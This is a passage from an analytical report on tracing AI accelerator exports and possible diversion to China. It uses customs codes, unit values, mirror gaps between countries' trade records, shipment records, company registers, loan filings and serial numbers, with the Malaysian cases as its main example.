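| Power equipment | Weak | None | Reasoning: factories and hospitals buy it too |

### One order from three buyers

Suppose a cloud company, a national weather service and a weapons laboratory each order a cluster of about 1,000 accelerators. Nvidia's *Major Components* lists the parts for a standard system of this size. The system has 127 servers holding 1,016 B200 accelerators, with 48 switches to connect them and another 16 for storage. The network between the accelerators needs 2,044 cables and 2,048 transceivers. Everything fits in 38 racks with 108 power distribution units.

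If all three buyers chose this product, their orders would be almost identical. Lockwood, a supercomputing engineer, notes that customers can change only minor things, such as the number of servers in a rack, the cable lengths, and the rack and power unit models. Those choices depend on the building. Nvidia also offers a single blueprint for its GB200 clusters to businesses, universities, research institutes and the public sector.

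The orders would differ more if the buyers commissioned their own designs. The weapons laboratory might add thousands of ordinary processors for older simulation programs that nobody has rewritten for accelerators. Mission will have 2,300 standalone processors alongside its accelerators, according to Nvidia. A weather service with old forecasting programs might want ordinary processors for the same reason, so they would be better evidence of simulation than of weapons. The weather service would probably also buy a large archive for observations and, because a late forecast is useless, a backup machine. A cloud company would have less need for the extra processors, and its storage would depend on its customers.

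Networks can differ too. The French weapons computer uses a network developed by its builder, Eviden, whereas Mission and Vision will use Nvidia's InfiniBand. An analyst who saw Eviden's network in an order would learn more about the supplier than about the cluster's purpose. Cooling would depend mainly on the server model and the site.

Even an unusual part may not be enough to change an analyst's mind. Suppose one in a hundred orders of this size comes from a weapons laboratory, and that such laboratories are five times as likely as other buyers to add thousands of ordinary processors. Finding those processors in an order would raise the chance that a weapons laboratory placed it from 1 per cent to about 5 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a modest difference between buyers matters little when nearly all of them are civilian.

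The paperwork for an order would be more useful evidence than the parts. A weapons laboratory might require installers with security clearances, delivery to a guarded site, and the right to keep failed disks instead of returning them, though banks and hospitals sometimes keep failed disks too. A buyer that wanted to stay hidden could send the equipment to an ordinary warehouse and hire its own installers.

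The buyer named in trade records may also not be the hardware's end user. NOAA, the US weather agency, plans to finish moving its forecasting computers to the commercial cloud by December 2027, with Google as its main provider. Hardware that Google bought to produce NOAA's forecasts would then appear in the records as a cloud company's purchase.

### Proportions between parts

The number of switches per accelerator can reveal how large a network the buyer planned. In Nvidia's design, each accelerator connects to a leaf switch, and the leaf switches connect to one another through spine switches. For every accelerator to communicate at full speed, each needs three switch ports: two on a leaf switch, facing down to the server and up to the spine, and one on the spine itself. The number of switches is therefore:

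switches = accelerators × ports per accelerator ÷ ports per switch

The QM9700 has 64 ports, so 1,024 accelerators, at three ports each, need 1,024 × 3 ÷ 64 = 48 switches, or 4.7 per 100 accelerators. This two-layer arrangement can connect at most 2,048 accelerators. A larger cluster needs a third layer of core switches and five ports per accelerator, so 4,096 accelerators need 320 switches, or 7.8 per 100. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* gives the same counts. An order for 1,000 accelerators and about 80 of these switches might therefore be the first instalment of a much larger cluster. If the order includes only ten switches, the buyer may be planning many small groups of machines, or may be getting the other switches elsewhere.

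An analyst has to know the switch model before using these ratios. Cisco's design for up to 4,608 accelerators uses 328 switches, or 7.1 per 100 accelerators, in only two layers. In Cisco's 72-accelerator racks, each accelerator uses one or two network ports, depending on whether the buyer wants a second parallel network, so the number of cables can double without any more accelerators.

Split or combined purchases also distort the proportions. IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler's CAPEX* reports that shortages in 2026 have pushed cloud companies from two or three suppliers of optical parts to between five and seven. One supplier's records would then cover only a fraction of a cluster's transceivers. C4ADS found that Chinese institutions often buy restricted Nvidia chips as part of large orders for many products, so a single contract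 can mix parts for several projects.

Many fast switches would once have been a fairly clear sign of training. To train a large model, thousands of accelerators work on one task and keep exchanging results. Inference, which means running a finished model, needs fewer chips working together because different servers can answer different users. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes restricting the links between small groups of chips so that a large training run would take, for example, 100 times longer.

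Inference now needs fast links between chips too. In *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a cybersecurity director estimates that running a frontier model takes at least 8 to 16 accelerators, and 72 or more for a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many smaller networks, but uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Operators spread these networks over many chips, which must exchange data constantly. This is one person's estimate, but a single Nvidia GB300 NVL72 rack also holds 72 accelerators.

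Fast links inside a rack are therefore compatible with either training or inference. A full-speed network across hundreds of servers is better evidence of training, since running one copy of a model seldom takes so many machines. But a company may build such a network so that it can switch between the two uses, so the network shows that the cluster could train a large model, but not whether it does. If inspectors could confirm that no fast network connected the servers, they would have stronger evidence against large-scale training, because a large training run there would be extremely slow.

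### Treating every advanced accelerator as strategic

Some researchers conclude that governments should control all advanced accelerators, whoever buys them, partly because military use is hard to identify. An operator can move a cluster from civilian to military work by loading different software. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* stresses that American companies have no control over how customers use the chips after the sale. A government that waited for proof of military use might get it only after the work was finished.

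It might also have trouble finding the chips by then. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. The hypothetical order of 1,000 accelerators falls well below that size. New chips are easier to track, because TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and only three companies make high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would go much further than current export rules, prohibiting anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site.

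The main objection is that rules this broad treat ordinary buyers as potential weapons programmes. The 64 chips that trained part of the Swiss weather model each contain one H100, so together they are four times the 16-chip limit. The treaty would still allow the weather researchers to use them, but only under monitoring. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that US controls on whole countries already affect harmless uses along with military ones. They would prefer to verify what exported chips do, although they acknowledge that many of the necessary technologies don't yet exist or haven't been seriously tested.

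It is also hard to say where the category ends. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes how chip designers are adding AI features to ordinary processors, and US controls have begun to cover these processors. Another CSET analysis favours using existing "catch-all" controls, which can require a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows of a dangerous use. These controls are more selective, but they depend on the exporter knowing the user's purpose, which is seldom clear from the parts.

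There is a stronger case for counting all advanced accelerators than for suspecting everyone who buys them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and most of the rest belong to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. An analyst who treated every untraced chip as a sign of a secret programme would suspect more than a fifth of the world's AI chips. If governments did the same, more ordinary companies would have a reason to hide their purchases.

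## Reading AI hardware in customs statistics

Customs statistics are the easiest trade records for outside analysts to get. Most governments publish the value of their imports and exports every month, by HS code and partner country. Analysts can compare two countries' records of the same trade to look for shipments that one of them missed. The figures cover a great deal of trade, but no internationally shared code covers only AI hardware, and customs officers open few of the shipments they record.

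### Four codes that hold AI hardware

The first four digits of an HS code give a broad heading, and the next two narrow it down. Heading 8471 covers computers, 8473 covers their parts, and 8542 covers integrated circuits. Countries add their own digits after the sixth, so six digits is the finest level at which an analyst can compare any two countries. Most AI hardware falls under four six-digit codes.

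| HS code | Scope | AI hardware in it | What else it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 | Processing units of computers | Complete AI servers, such as Nvidia's DGX | Ordinary servers, desktop computers sold without a screen |
| 8471.80 | Other units of computers | HGX baseboards, which carry a server's accelerators | Computer units that fit no narrower code |
| 8473.30 | Parts and accessories of computers | Accelerators mounted on cards | Gaming cards, motherboards, cases and laptop parts |
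| 8542.31 | Processors and controllers | Bare accelerator chips | Processors for phones, cars and appliances |

*The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (de Soyres, Haag and colleagues, 2026), a paper by economists at the US Federal Reserve Board, measures AI trade by adding up the first three codes. It leaves out 8471.30, which covers laptops, and 8542.31, which mixes AI chips with many others. The United States has a ten-digit code for graphics processors within 8542.31, but records far fewer imports under it than Nvidia's production would suggest. The economists think most of these chips enter the country mounted on cards or inside servers, so customs counts them under the other codes. An analyst who searched only for chips would therefore miss most of the trade.

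The three codes accounted for more than $272 billion of world trade in the first half of 2025, 65 per cent more than a year earlier. They make up about 2 per cent of world trade in goods. The World Trade Organization's list of roughly 100 product lines, which includes raw silicon and chipmaking machines, covers about 15 per cent. *Trade in AI-Related Products*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, used a language model to sort the ten-digit US codes and classed 23 per cent of US imports in 2025 as AI-related. Broad lists are useful for studying the AI boom's economic effects, but the three codes are better for counting accelerators because most of the extra codes cover goods that contain none.

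### Value per item and per kilogram

Many customs offices also publish the number or weight of the goods, and an analyst can use these to calculate a unit value:

unit value = declared value ÷ number of items (or kilograms)

A laptop might cost $700. A server with eight H100s, at about $31,000 per chip, would cost about $250,000, which is more than 350 times as much as the laptop and about 25 times as much as an ordinary server at $10,000.

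Counting items can mislead, because one item may be a single board, a server or a rack with 72 accelerators. Weight is a more consistent basis for comparing value. An eight-chip server weighing roughly 130 kg is worth about $1,900 per kilogram, compared with $350 for a 2 kg laptop and $400 for an ordinary 25 kg server. At the same price per chip, a 72-accelerator rack weighing nearly two tons would be worth about $1,200 per kilogram, because its weight includes more cooling and power equipment. Loose accelerator cards can exceed $20,000 per kilogram. These are round figures, but the differences are large enough to help distinguish types of hardware.

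Published statistics usually give only the average for all the goods under a code. If the analyst knows typical values for AI servers and for everything else, the share of AI servers by weight is:

share by weight = (average − value of other goods) ÷ (value of AI servers − value of other goods)

Suppose the average value under 8471.50 is $1,000 per kilogram, with AI servers worth $1,900 per kilogram and other machines $400. AI servers would then be 40 per cent of the weight and 76 per cent of the value. But if the other machines had a lot of memory and were worth $700 per kilogram, AI servers would be only 25 per cent of the weight and about 48 per cent of the value. Unit values can show fairly reliably that a shipment was not laptops, but they are less reliable for estimating how many AI servers it contained.

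### Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia

In 2025, the researcher Lennart Heim drew attention to a surge in Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia, which Tom's Hardware reported in *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. Taiwan recorded $1.87 billion of these exports in March 2025, compared with $402 million in March 2024 and $3.4 million in March 2023. The April 2025 total was higher, at $2.74 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*.

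It is unclear which customs code these figures cover. Tom's Hardware describes them as covering all of heading 8471, from cheap notebooks to AI servers, while Heim's post refers to the narrower 8471.80, which excludes laptops. If the broader description is right, $1.87 billion would buy about 2.7 million laptops at $700 each. That is an implausible number for one month in a country of about 35 million people, so most of the money probably went on more expensive machines. If all of it went on AI servers at $31,000 per accelerator, Malaysia received about 60,000 accelerators in March. That is close to an upper limit, because some of the money must have gone on other equipment.

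The most common innocent explanation was Malaysia's data-centre boom. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025) put Malaysian data-centre capacity at about 1.3 gigawatts, with another 3 gigawatts under development. At roughly one kilowatt each, 60,000 H100s would need about 60 megawatts, less than 5 per cent of the existing capacity. Much of that capacity was presumably already in use, but Malaysia could plausibly have absorbed the imports.

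Buyers may also have been stockpiling. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration later abandoned, was due to take effect on 15 May 2025, so companies that expected to need a licence had good reason to buy in March and April. A third possibility is that Malaysian buyers were sending the hardware on to China. The timing fits this too, because Taiwan's exports had started to climb in December 2023, soon after the United States tightened its controls.

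Heim raised a fourth possibility, that companies were processing the goods in Malaysia before shipping them elsewhere. TrendForce (2025), citing Taiwan's *Economic Daily News*, reports that the server maker Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in the Malaysian state of Johor in 2023. Super Micro began shipping from its new capacity there, of up to 5,000 racks a month, at the end of 2024. If the figures are for 8471.80, they may largely represent baseboards going to factories like these. The finished servers could have gone to any country, including the United States.

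### What later evidence favoured

Stockpiling before the deadline probably explains part of Malaysia's surge in March and April, but it can't explain growth that had begun more than a year earlier. If stockpiling had been the main cause, imports should have jumped before the deadline and dropped afterwards, as they did in China and Hong Kong. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom, Accessible Data* (2026) shows that their combined imports under the three codes rose from $8.8 billion in February 2025 to $18.7 billion in March, then fell to $9.4 billion by July. World imports also jumped in March, from $35.4 billion to $52.3 billion, but stayed above $46 billion through July.

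There is good evidence that much of the hardware was for data centres in Malaysia, though not always for Malaysian users. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Chinese clients were the main customers of Malaysian cloud data centres. Fortune (2025) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia servers there. Malaysia investigated and found no evidence of illicit trade in advanced chips. If the *Journal*'s report is right, the servers stayed in Malaysia and only the finished models were meant to go to China, so customs offices would have had no hardware shipment to China to record.

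Evidence of onward shipment came from individual companies. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by the research institute Epoch AI, cites reporting that the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. That leaves about 50,000, or 37 per cent, unaccounted for. These processors were not necessarily smuggled, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

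A more direct case emerged in November 2026, when a rack of 72 restricted Blackwell chips turned up in a Shanghai data centre. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte traced the serial numbers to a customer in Malaysia that had received the rack in late 2025. Gigabyte says it had the necessary export permits and a signed agreement against diversion, and has asked the customer for an explanation. The rack proves that some chips went from Malaysia to China, but it shows very little about how many others did.

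Most of the AI servers that went to buyers in Malaysia probably stayed in data centres there, often for Chinese customers, while a significant minority probably went on to China. The main evidence that most stayed is Nvidia's catalogue of one company's hardware, so the proportion is very uncertain.

After the US rule of 19 November 2026, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. If Taiwan's exports to Malaysia fall in the following months, the pause would be enough to explain the drop, so it would not be evidence that demand from China had weakened.

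### Comparing both countries' records

Import figures alone don't show whether goods moved on, but the next country's figures may. The difference between two countries' records of the same trade is called a mirror gap:

mirror gap = imports A records from B − exports B records to A

Economists developed this method to study tax evasion. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004), Fisman and Wei compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product. They found that more of the trade was missing from China's records where taxes were higher, and that each extra percentage point of tax went with about 3 per cent more evasion. They also found signs that importers declared highly taxed goods as similar goods with lower taxes.

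Their evidence was persuasive because it relied on the gaps between Hong Kong's and China's trade figures growing with the tax rate, not on the size of any single gap. Hong Kong and China might have counted their trade differently for many harmless reasons, but most of those would affect lightly and heavily taxed goods alike. Tax evasion was a good explanation for why the gaps were larger for heavily taxed goods.

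An importer who evades tax under-reports what comes in, so the exporter's figure is larger. AI chip smuggling should have the opposite effect. Someone breaking US export controls has to deceive people on the exporting side, but the Chinese importer has less reason to lie about the contents because, as Epoch AI notes, selling restricted chips is not illegal within China. If a smuggler hides servers from Malaysian customs and the buyer declares them accurately in China, China's import figure will be larger than Malaysia's export figure.

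### Innocent causes of a gap

A gap can also have several ordinary causes. Most countries include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not exports, so import figures tend to be slightly higher. The effect is very small for AI servers. Flying a 130 kg server at an illustrative rate of $10 per kilogram would cost $1,300, about half of one per cent of a $250,000 price.

Goods that leave one country in December may arrive in another in January. This delay can badly distort the figures for a single month, but its effect mostly cancels out over a year or two.

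Re-exports cause larger problems, because the two countries may not name each other as partners. Importing countries generally record where goods originated, as China does, while exporting countries record the last destination they know of. Suppose a factory in Johor makes a server and sells it to a distributor in Hong Kong, which sells it to a buyer in Shanghai. Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong, and China records an import from Malaysia. This creates a gap in the same direction as smuggling would, even if everyone declared everything correctly.

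The same rule can hide real diversion. If a smuggler moved a Taiwanese-made server through Malaysia and the Chinese importer declared its origin truthfully, China would record an import from Taiwan, and the server would not add to the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures. Diverted servers add to that gap only if they were made in Malaysia or the importer said they were.

Countries can also put the same product under different codes. Taiwan's trade with the United States is a useful test of how much this matters, since few of these traders have a reason to conceal AI hardware. In July 2025 the United States recorded $8.94 billion of imports from Taiwan under 8471.50, while Taiwan recorded $3.86 billion of exports. Across all three codes, the United States recorded $12.92 billion and Taiwan $13.28 billion, a difference of about 3 per cent. De Soyres and colleagues point out that the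 two countries had put much of the same trade under different codes.

A single code can be just as misleading over longer periods. The Federal Reserve figures for 2024 add up to $31.8 billion of Taiwanese exports under 8471.80 but only $6.7 billion of US imports, with no suggestion of smuggling. Combining the three codes reduced the difference to $6.9 billion, or 13 per cent of Taiwan's total, which is still a large unexplained sum.

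Timing probably explains some of the monthly differences. In January 2025 the United States recorded $1.4 billion more than Taiwan under the three codes, and in February it recorded $2.1 billion less. Each gap was more than a quarter of Taiwan's total and could have looked suspicious to an analyst who saw only that month.

### Chinese server imports from Malaysia

Epoch AI found that Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is $3.2 billion, or 84 per cent of the Chinese figure. A gap in this direction would appear if exporters hid servers from Malaysian customs and importers declared them in China.

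Freight and timing can't plausibly explain the gap. Freight and insurance would have to cost more than five times as much as the servers to account for all of it. Shipments in transit at the beginning or end of the 24-month period should affect at most about a month's trade.

China and Malaysia may have recorded the same machines under different codes, which is a much more serious alternative explanation. China's figure is a little over six times Malaysia's, not far from the nearly fivefold difference between Taiwan and the United States under 8471.80. If Malaysia recorded the machines as computer parts or "other units", adding those codes could close much of the gap. The Taiwanese case suggests comparing all three codes for both countries before interpreting a gap in one.

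Trade through Hong Kong or Singapore is the other strong alternative explanation, especially as Malaysia has large server factories. One check would be to add up Malaysia's recorded server exports to China, Hong Kong and Singapore. If the total were still far below $3.8 billion, rerouting could not explain the whole gap. A larger total would not prove that rerouting explained it, since many of those servers would have stayed in Hong Kong or Singapore.

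Goods that pass through a free-trade zone without formally entering Malaysia may also be missing from its export statistics, even when the shipper describes them honestly. China could still record their arrival.

Changes over time allow a test closer to Fisman and Wei's. On 14 July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits and at least 30 days' notice for exports of high-performance US AI chips, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). Before then, exporters had reason to worry about US law but less reason to deceive Malaysian customs. If concealment caused the gap, the gap should have widened after July relative to the one for ordinary computer equipment. A difference in coding should have affected both periods about equally.

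The goods may have been legal even if they are missing from Malaysia's records. Chinese companies could lawfully buy servers containing Nvidia's H20 until April 2025, and ordinary servers throughout. The value per kilogram of China's imports would help rule out ordinary servers, but it probably wouldn't distinguish H20 servers from servers with restricted chips, because both are expensive for their weight.

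The gap is moderate evidence that restricted servers moved from Malaysia to China, partly because Gigabyte's serial numbers show that at least one rack took that route. It is poor evidence of how many servers moved.

### Converting the gap into chips

An analyst who still wants a number has to decide how much of the gap consists of AI servers and what they cost:

accelerators = gap × share that is AI servers ÷ server price per accelerator

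Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion of hardware in the Super Micro case contained about 80,000 chips, or roughly $31,000 per chip. If the entire $3.2 billion gap were AI servers at the same price per chip, it would amount to about 103,000 chips.

The price per chip differs in other cases. It works out at $25,000 for two of the alleged diversions in Epoch AI's table and about $34,000 for Megaspeed's imports. Brokers can charge much more. Liu's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* describes a Chinese appliance company that ordered 300 servers, each with eight H100s, through a broker in Malaysia for $120 million, or $400,000 per server and $50,000 per chip.

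| Price per accelerator | Basis | If the whole gap is AI servers | If half of it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | Two alleged diversions listed by Epoch AI | 128,000 | 64,000 |
| $31,000 | Super Micro case, Epoch AI | 103,000 | 52,000 |
| $34,000 | Megaspeed's imports, Epoch AI | 94,000 | 47,000 |
| $50,000 | A broker's order, Liu | 64,000 | 32,000 |

The reasonable range is therefore at least fourfold, from 32,000 to 128,000 chips, even assuming the gap reflects smuggling. The lower prices may fit better if importers declared what a foreign supplier charged, because much of a smuggler's mark-up may come later, when a dealer resells the chips inside China. Importers could also understate the value to reduce import taxes. If they declared half the real price, the gap would represent twice as many chips.

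The amount of computing power also depends on the type of chip. Epoch AI converts the 80,000 chips in the Super Micro case to about 141,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), because it assumes that half were the more powerful B200. With the same mixture, 103,000 accelerators would supply about 182,000 H100e. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted entirely of H20s, it would represent only about 39,000 H100e. This figure is based on Epoch AI's estimate that China bought almost $18 billion of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100e, or roughly $82,000 per H100e.

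Even the highest of these results is well below Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The two numbers are compatible, since chips could also have reached China through other countries or under false descriptions. An analyst shouldn't add them together, because both may include the same servers.

### When the declaration is false

A seizure in 2026 shows how easily a smuggler can keep AI servers out of these calculations. On 5 June, customs officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips, worth 52.9 million ringgit (about $13 million), in the free-trade zone at Kuala Lumpur International Airport. The shipper had declared the servers as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit destination, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*.

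On 15 October, officers at the same airport found another 30 servers, worth about $12.2 million, which the shipper had declared as electric components. Associated Press (2026) reports that officials linked the servers to a syndicate behind five attempts, including the one in June. Officials said both shipments were bound for another Asian country but did not name it. China is a plausible destination, but *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* (Tom's Hardware) notes that the type of chip and the intended recipient are also unknown.

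The October servers were worth about $407,000 each, close to the price Liu reports for a server with eight H100s. The June servers were worth about $181,000 each, so they may have contained fewer or older chips. An analyst could make this comparison only because customs officers had opened the shipments and valued the contents.

The two false descriptions would have affected the statistics differently. "Computer components" would probably fall under 8473.30, so an analyst looking for servers under 8471.50 would have missed the shipment, but one who added the three codes together would have included its value. "Electric components" would probably fall outside all three codes, so neither analyst would have counted the October servers.

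A smuggler can also disguise the unit value by under-declaring the price. At about 130 kg each, the 72 servers in the June shipment would weigh about 9,400 kg and be worth nearly $1,400 per kilogram, which is suspiciously high for ordinary parts. If the smuggler declared the correct weight but a value of $50 per kilogram, the total would be about $470,000. More than 96 per cent of the shipment's value would be missing, and the published average would look normal.

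Mirror gaps reveal false declarations only when the exporter and importer declare the goods differently. If a Malaysian exporter calls a server an electric component and the Chinese importer calls it a server, China's recorded server imports from Malaysia will exceed Malaysia's recorded server exports to China. If both call it an electric component, there will be no gap. Shippers can also hide goods by declaring Malaysia as a transit point, because goods in transit may not be counted in its import or export totals. The absence of a mirror gap is therefore weak evidence against diversion, particularly since smugglers know that analysts look for one.

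Records of individual shipments add company names and cargo descriptions, but a false description can still hide the chips. C4ADS (2026) counted only chips explicitly named in its documents and trade data, and considers its total almost certainly too low.

The seizures also do little to confirm the size of Epoch AI's $3.2 billion gap. All five cases linked to the syndicate came to just over $25 million, less than 1 per cent of the gap, and the two known seizures took place after the period the gap covers.

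## Tracing individual shipments, companies and serial numbers

The record of a single shipment can sometimes show which company received a server, which national trade totals can't. A serial number can connect a machine to its maker and first buyer. Analysts combine both with company registers and loan documents to follow hardware from a factory to a data centre. They can learn a lot about particular machines this way, but very little about how many others took the same route.

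### Who publishes shipment records

A bill of lading is a carrier's receipt for cargo. It lists the sender, the consignee (the party due to receive the goods) and a short description of the contents. A customs declaration adds an HS code and usually a quantity and value. Trade-data companies such as ImportGenius and Big Trade Data collect these records and let customers search them by company or product.

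The United States releases manifests for sea cargo but not air freight, and companies can ask it to withhold their names. Commercial databases also carry shipment records from India, Vietnam, Malaysia and Indonesia. China, Singapore, Taiwan, Japan and the European Union generally publish totals without company names. If more diversion cases come to light in Malaysia or Vietnam than in Singapore, that may be partly because analysts can search Malaysian and Vietnamese records.

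A country that withholds its trade records can still appear in its partners' records. All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) traced six shipments of A100 and H100 chips, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. Its trade data showed A100s moving from Nvidia's Singapore branch through Taiwan to Vietnam. One trail ran from a Vietnamese company with "Etron" in its name to Suzhou Etron Technologies in China. The shared name suggests the companies are related, which an analyst could check in company registers.

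Shipment records can also reveal an unlikely trader. *Indian Company Allegedly Found Shipping NVIDIA AI Chips From Malaysia To Russia* (Law, 2024) relays a Bloomberg report, based on data from the trade-tracking firms ImportGenius and NBD, about a little-known pharmaceutical company in Mumbai. A drug company has little obvious reason to export AI chips, so an analyst would want to know who was really buying them.

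Many trade records are too vague to identify the chips in a shipment. In October 2026 Foshan Runli Technology, a Chinese reseller, advertised 80 servers with Nvidia's restricted B300 chips, which it claimed were in Malaysia and could go to Russia through Hong Kong. TechRadar's *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (2026) reports an analysis by WireScreen, a business-intelligence firm, of trade data showing that Runli had sent servers and semiconductors to Russian companies. The data didn't identify the maker of the processors, and WireScreen could not confirm that any shipment contained restricted Nvidia chips. The advertisement is also weak evidence, since a reseller can offer stock that it only hopes to obtain.

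### Fifty shipments worth $13.4 million

In *Covert Compute*, C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is close to the price of one server with eight H100s. At $31,000 per chip, the 50 shipments would contain about 430 chips, less than 0.1 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025.

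The total is small mainly because the count includes only shipments whose paperwork named the chips. Some of the exporters who named them may have been careless, and others may have seen no need to hide the model from Vietnamese or Indian customs officers, who do not enforce US export rules. C4ADS had earlier found a Vietnamese company that appeared to import servers from Taiwan that were marked as containing restricted Nvidia chips.

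A single mislabelled shipment can be worth nearly as much as all 50. In May 2025 a cargo worth $11 million flew from Malaysia to Shanghai, addressed to Shanghai Kezhan. The customs document described it as "storage chassis" (Bloomberg reporting in The Straits Times, *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*), so a search for chip names would not have found it.

The HS code and price in the same record contradicted the description. The code, 8471.50, covers complete servers. The price, $264,108 per unit, was far too high for a chassis but plausible for a server with eight of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. At that price, $11 million would buy about 42 servers with about 330 accelerators in total. A storage server full of expensive flash memory might cost as much, so the record is good evidence that the description was false or careless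 but does not prove that the shipment contained accelerators.

Analysts also look for missing weights, suspiciously round values and consignees whose business doesn't fit the cargo. Honest shippers make mistakes too, so one oddity is weak evidence, but several in the same record are harder to explain as errors.

Some false paperwork never appears in a trade database. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that the buyers allegedly used false end-user documents. One shipment of 27 servers, worth about $7.6 million, allegedly went to Kuala Lumpur and then to a buyer in China. The shipping record for the first leg could have been accurate and still looked like an ordinary sale to Malaysia.

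### Company registers and loan filings

Company registers help an analyst find out who owns or controls a consignee. In February 2024 Shanghai Kezhan added "imports and exports" to its registered activities, and so did Shanghai Shuoyao, another company active at the same data centre. That month the Chinese games company 7Road acquired 16.7 per cent of Kezhan through a subsidiary. 7Road was also the original parent of Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under US investigation. An analyst can use these links to decide where to look next, but they do not show that any of the companies moved a particular machine.

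Company registers record legal ownership, which can differ from control, so they can mislead an analyst about who runs a company. The Los Angeles Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026) reports that by November 2023 company records no longer listed Huang as a Megaspeed director, and all her shares had passed to a businessman's company. Yet Singapore's government, which began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025, identified her as the company's chief executive at the time and one of its key controllers.

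Loan filings are better for locating hardware. When a company pledges servers as collateral, the lender needs a description precise enough to claim those machines if the borrower doesn't repay. The borrower also has little reason to hide restricted chips from a Chinese bank, because selling them is not illegal in China. But the borrower may overstate their value to get a larger loan.

Reuters examined dozens of filings in a Chinese central-bank registry and found that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to 764 AI servers and modules, valued at $270 million, to raise money. Century Litong, a server-rental company, accounted for up to 512 of them, and another company pledged 252 modules. According to The Straits Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China*, the records do not show whether the machines contained prohibited chips, or how and when they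 entered China. The values may also include some equipment twice, for example if an owner refinanced it.

One filing describes 128 servers with eight processors each, or 1,024 in total, and a computing power of "989 PFLOPs" (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second). This suggests chips in the H100 family. An H100 is rated at about 989 teraflops, or trillion calculations a second, at a precision common in AI training. The filing's total works out at about 966 teraflops per chip, 2 per cent below that rating, whereas 1,024 of the weaker H20s would supply only about 150 petaflops. The borrower might instead have copied the rating for one chip and used the wrong unit, but that would also suggest the H100 family.

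That still doesn't show that anyone broke US rules. The H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, has the same rating, and Nvidia could sell it there legally until October 2023. The servers might have arrived before then.

Another inventory listed more than 10,000 Nvidia network cards at the Shanghai data centre. That would be enough for about 1,250 eight-chip servers if each accelerator used one card, or about 625 if each used two. The loan records list 764 machines. The cards are good evidence that the site's operators planned a large cluster, but they do not show how many accelerators the operators had.

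### One rack from Malaysia to Shanghai

The best documented trace, that of the Blackwell rack found in Shanghai, also began with a loan. In November 2026 filings from Shanghai Innovation Bank, Bloomberg found that Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged the rack, a GB300 NVL72, as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $14 million). The filings listed a serial number for the rack and gave its location as the Yangtze River Delta Project, a large data centre in Shanghai.

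This is strong evidence that the rack was in China, because a lender accepted it as security. But the evidence is on paper, and a dishonest borrower could in principle copy a serial number from a rack elsewhere. The loan's size is a poor guide to the rack's price. Racks of the previous model sold for about $3 million each in an Indonesian deal, so the bank may well have taken other security too.

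Bloomberg then entered the serial number in a public warranty database, which identified Gigabyte as the manufacturer and gave a model name that matched its GB300 NVL72. The match makes it very unlikely that the number was invented, but it does not prove that all 72 accelerators were still inside, since a rack's serial number does not track each chip. In other alleged schemes, smugglers removed accelerators from servers after an inspection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*.

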